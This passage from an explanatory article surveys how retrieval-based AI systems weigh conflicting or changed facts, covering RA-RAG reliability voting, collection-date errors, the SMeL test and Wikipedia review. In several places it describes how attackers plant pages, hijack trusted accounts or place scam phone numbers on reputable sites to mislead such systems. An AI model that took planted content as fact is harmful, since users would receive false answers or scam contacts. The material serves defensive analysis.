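Adding a date to the prompt can also make a model less accurate. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) studied the date on which a system collected a page, which can differ from the date the page was last changed. If a system saved a newer version of a page yesterday and fetches an old copy today, the older text has the later collection date.

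Researchers gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, such as an older one that named an athlete's former team and a newer one that named the current team. The prompt stated when each version was written and when it was collected. For a question about 10 January, one prompt listed the newer version as collected on the 10th and the older one on the 11th, and another prompt swapped the collection dates. The swap should not have mattered because the texts and their revision dates stayed the same. But across 595 pages, giving the older version the collection date that matched the question lowered the accuracy of five openly available models by 38 to 51 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%.

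Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped. On a separate set of 128 pages, the losses with that instruction were still 38 to 51 points. Swapping dates had much less effect when both dates were months after the question.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 changed by no more than 2.3 points on the same 128 pages, so the best recent models seem to have largely overcome this weakness. A developer who uses a weaker model can leave collection dates out of the prompt, or have a program choose the latest version written by the date in question. The second method raised the five open models' accuracy by 15 to 31 points on questions about an earlier date. However, it requires knowing that the two texts are versions of the same page, and it can discard a later correction of a mistake. It also doesn't help with ten unrelated pages about company X.

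### Learning which sources are reliable

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose a system called RA-RAG that gives more weight to sources with better records. It learns these weights before users ask their questions:

1. A language model answers a set of checking questions separately from each source's documents.
2. The system takes a vote on each question, at first with equal weights.
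3. It calculates each source's reliability, w, as the share of its answers that matched the winning answer. Questions that the source didn't address don't count.
4. It gives each source the weight Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

One RA-RAG example asks when the eighth season of the TV series *Shameless* began. Two of six sources answered November 2018, one answered November 2017, and the others didn't know. A simple majority vote chose 2018, which was wrong. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two sources that answered 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32, and of the one that answered 2017 at 0.89. The formula gave 2018 a combined weight of about 1.5 and 2017 a weight of about 4.3, so RA-RAG correctly chose 2017.

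For company X, weighting pages by source reliability would rarely be enough on its own. Suppose each of the ten pages comes from a different source. The two that name Brown have a reliability of 0.95 and score 8.5 each, for a total of 17. The eight that name Adams have a reliability of 0.6 and score 5 each, for a total of 40. Even if Brown's two sources had perfect records, Brown would win only if the other eight had an average reliability below about 0.33.

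To save money, RA-RAG also consults sources in order of reliability and stops once four have given an answer, which would change this result. It would read the two pages about Brown and only two about Adams, so Brown would win by 17 to 10. If the pages about Brown came from the two least reliable sources, RA-RAG would not count them. With this feature, RA-RAG can accept a change after two reports if they come from the best sources, but it ignores a small site that is the first to report the truth.

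Stopping early also makes the method affordable. Consulting all 1,000 simulated sources took 1,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini and cost about 9.6 cents per question. Stopping after four answers took about nine calls and cost less than a tenth of a cent, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues also tested their method of estimating reliability on real claims by two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. The estimates were close to the true shares of accurate claims. For the X account, for example, the estimate was 66% and the true share was 74%. The system judged individual claims correctly 95% and 93% of the time for the politicians but only 80% of the time for the account, where calling every post true would have been right 74% of the time. Hwang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a shortage of sources that could corroborate recent posts.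 A system that tries to confirm a change on the day it happens has the same shortage.

### Trusted sites that mislead and obscure sites that don't

A source's good record doesn't guarantee that its new content is true. Hwang and colleagues warn that a hacker could take over a reliable account and publish many falsehoods before the system next updated its source weights. Attackers can sometimes post on reputable sites without hacking them, as the operators of the airline scam did when they put phone numbers on government and university websites. RA-RAG can treat a single account as a source, which would separate a university's official pages from posts by strangers.

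Disreputable sites can also hold useful evidence. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected 16,331 documents from Reddit about political claims and classed 2,685 as supporting the correct verdict, 1,812 as misleading and the rest as irrelevant. Blocking Reddit would have removed more helpful documents than misleading ones. These labels depend on how each document affected a language model's verdict, so they measure usefulness to a model more than truth.

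For some facts, the best source has no general reputation. A small shop's website, for example, is the best authority on the shop's phone number. But the system first has to establish which website belongs to the shop, and the scammers who copied Russell & Bromley's site exploited that difficulty.

### Do models use what they know about sources?

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured whether models ignore bad sources when instructed to. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven kinds of source, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to unattributed conspiracy theories. Each document came with a matching web address or label.

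In one task, a reliable document and an unreliable one gave slightly different figures, such as for the same agency's budget. GPT-4o failed to give the reliable document's figure in 10% to 34% of cases, depending on the pair of sources. The reasoning model o4-mini failed in 1% to 7%.

The models did much worse when the only document that addressed the question was unreliable. They should have declined to answer, but o4-mini gave an answer at least 96% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but still answered 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the source. All the models could identify the better sources when asked directly. They seem to apply this ability mainly when a better source offers a competing answer, which may explain why a single web page was enough to get a false claim about a hot-dog champion accepted.

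Real articles were harder to tell apart. Ahdritz and Kleiman inserted conflicting details, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into pairs of news stories from Reuters and from unreliable sites. GPT-4o's error rate was 29%, against an average of 20% on the synthetic documents, probably because the real articles were more alike in style. Attackers who imitate news reports would benefit from the same similarity.

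These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But even a perfect score would not show that a model handles change well, because the reputable source was always right in the test, so a model could pass by choosing Britannica's answer every time. After a real change, an encyclopaedia may still have the old answer while a less reputable site already has the new one.

### Having people review changes

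Some editions of Wikipedia use a system called FlaggedRevs, which hides edits by newcomers and people without accounts until a trusted user approves them. Readers normally see the last approved version of a page.

In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 Wikipedia language editions that used prepublication moderation. They found it very effective at keeping low-quality edits out of public view. They also found some evidence that it discouraged people without accounts from contributing, but its effects on the amount and quality of contributions were moderate at most.

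The wait for review is usually short. Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* (2024) gives a median of 29 minutes for edits to the German edition by people who had not logged in. The average was 26 hours and 42 minutes because a few edits waited much longer, and about 5% took more than three days and 15 hours. These figures may be out of date, since users of the Polish edition complained on Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikipedia's bug tracker, that some numbers on their version of the page had hardly changed in years.

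If a live-web system waited 27 hours before accepting a change, it would be out of date 0.08% of the time on a fact that changes every four years and 16% of the time on a fact that changes weekly. Waiting therefore adds the least out-of-date time for facts that rarely change, which are also the facts whose first reports of a change deserve the least trust. However, many people may ask about a rare change on the day it happens, and they would get the old answer.

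Wikipedia's reviewers look for vandalism and obvious mistakes, so they could miss a plausible false claim about a new chief executive. Review also takes a lot of work. The German edition had 22,025 users with the right to approve edits, and a company would presumably have to pay its reviewers. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) reports that FlaggedRevs, Wikipedia's review system, spread to 25 language editions but later lost popularity in some of them.

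Waiting without review takes less work but is less dependable. It works if true reports attract more coverage and false ones disappear or attract corrections. But the false claim about the hot-dog contest gained support over time as more pages repeated it.

### Searching for independent confirmation

When a system finds a conflict, it can also search for more evidence immediately, which usually takes seconds or minutes. This resembles the second-alarm rule, under which a system acts only when a second source reports the change.

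*Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (2026) describes a method in which several copies of a model, say five, each write a search query and the system pools the results. This reduces the risk that one badly worded query misses the right page. But the sources may still not be independent, because all five queries can return the same planted pages or several copies of one press release.

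It would help more to search for evidence that an attacker would struggle to produce, such as an entry in an official register.

How much the system learns from this search depends on how likely the search is to find confirmation. Suppose it finds confirmation for 80% of real changes and 1% of false ones. If the first report had a 41% chance of being true, finding confirmation raises that to 98%, and finding none lowers it to 12%. For a small shop, perhaps only 20% of real changes have any independent confirmation. Finding confirmation would then raise the probability to 93%, but finding none would lower it only to 36%. A system that treated every unconfirmed report as false would reject most of the shop's real changes.

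Extra searches need not add much to the total, because most questions involve no conflict. If a system tracks 1,000 facts and finds conflicting reports about ten of them, five more searches for each of the ten would add 50 to the original 1,000. But the system has to notice the conflict and respond to it. The models that Shah and Ozgur tested ran hardly any more searches when a false article contradicted the true ones.

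### Reporting both versions

If the evidence is still unclear, the system can describe the disagreement, as Shen and colleagues suggested for ReliabilityRAG. It could also give the date of each report and mention that the company has not confirmed the change, so the user has a reason to check.

Reporting both versions is less useful than giving one answer, because someone who needs one name for a form still has to find out which is right. Suppose wrongly keeping the old answer and wrongly accepting the new one are equally harmful, and count the harm from a wrong answer as one unit. If the new report has a 41% chance of being true, keeping the old answer does an average of 0.41 units of harm, so reporting both versions is better if the inconvenience amounts to less than that. With two independent reports, accepting the change would do only 0.0015 units of harm on average, so reporting both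 would rarely be worthwhile.

Attackers can take advantage of these answers too. They could make a system sound unsure about a well-established fact by planting a few contrary pages. With a phone number, stating both versions would give the scammer's number to everyone who asked. A safer answer would warn the user that pages disagree and give only a number the system can trace to the airline's own website.

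Many tests would mark an answer wrong for giving both figures. Ahdritz and Kleiman did so, which was reasonable when one source was fan fiction. When Oh and colleagues swapped collection dates in fictional records and set Claude Fable 5.1 to use less reasoning, its accuracy fell by 14 points because they required an exact match. Yet 99.6% of its answers still included the right value, and many of those counted as wrong had added other text or mentioned both values. Developers who choose between models on scores like these may reject the one that tells users about a dispute.
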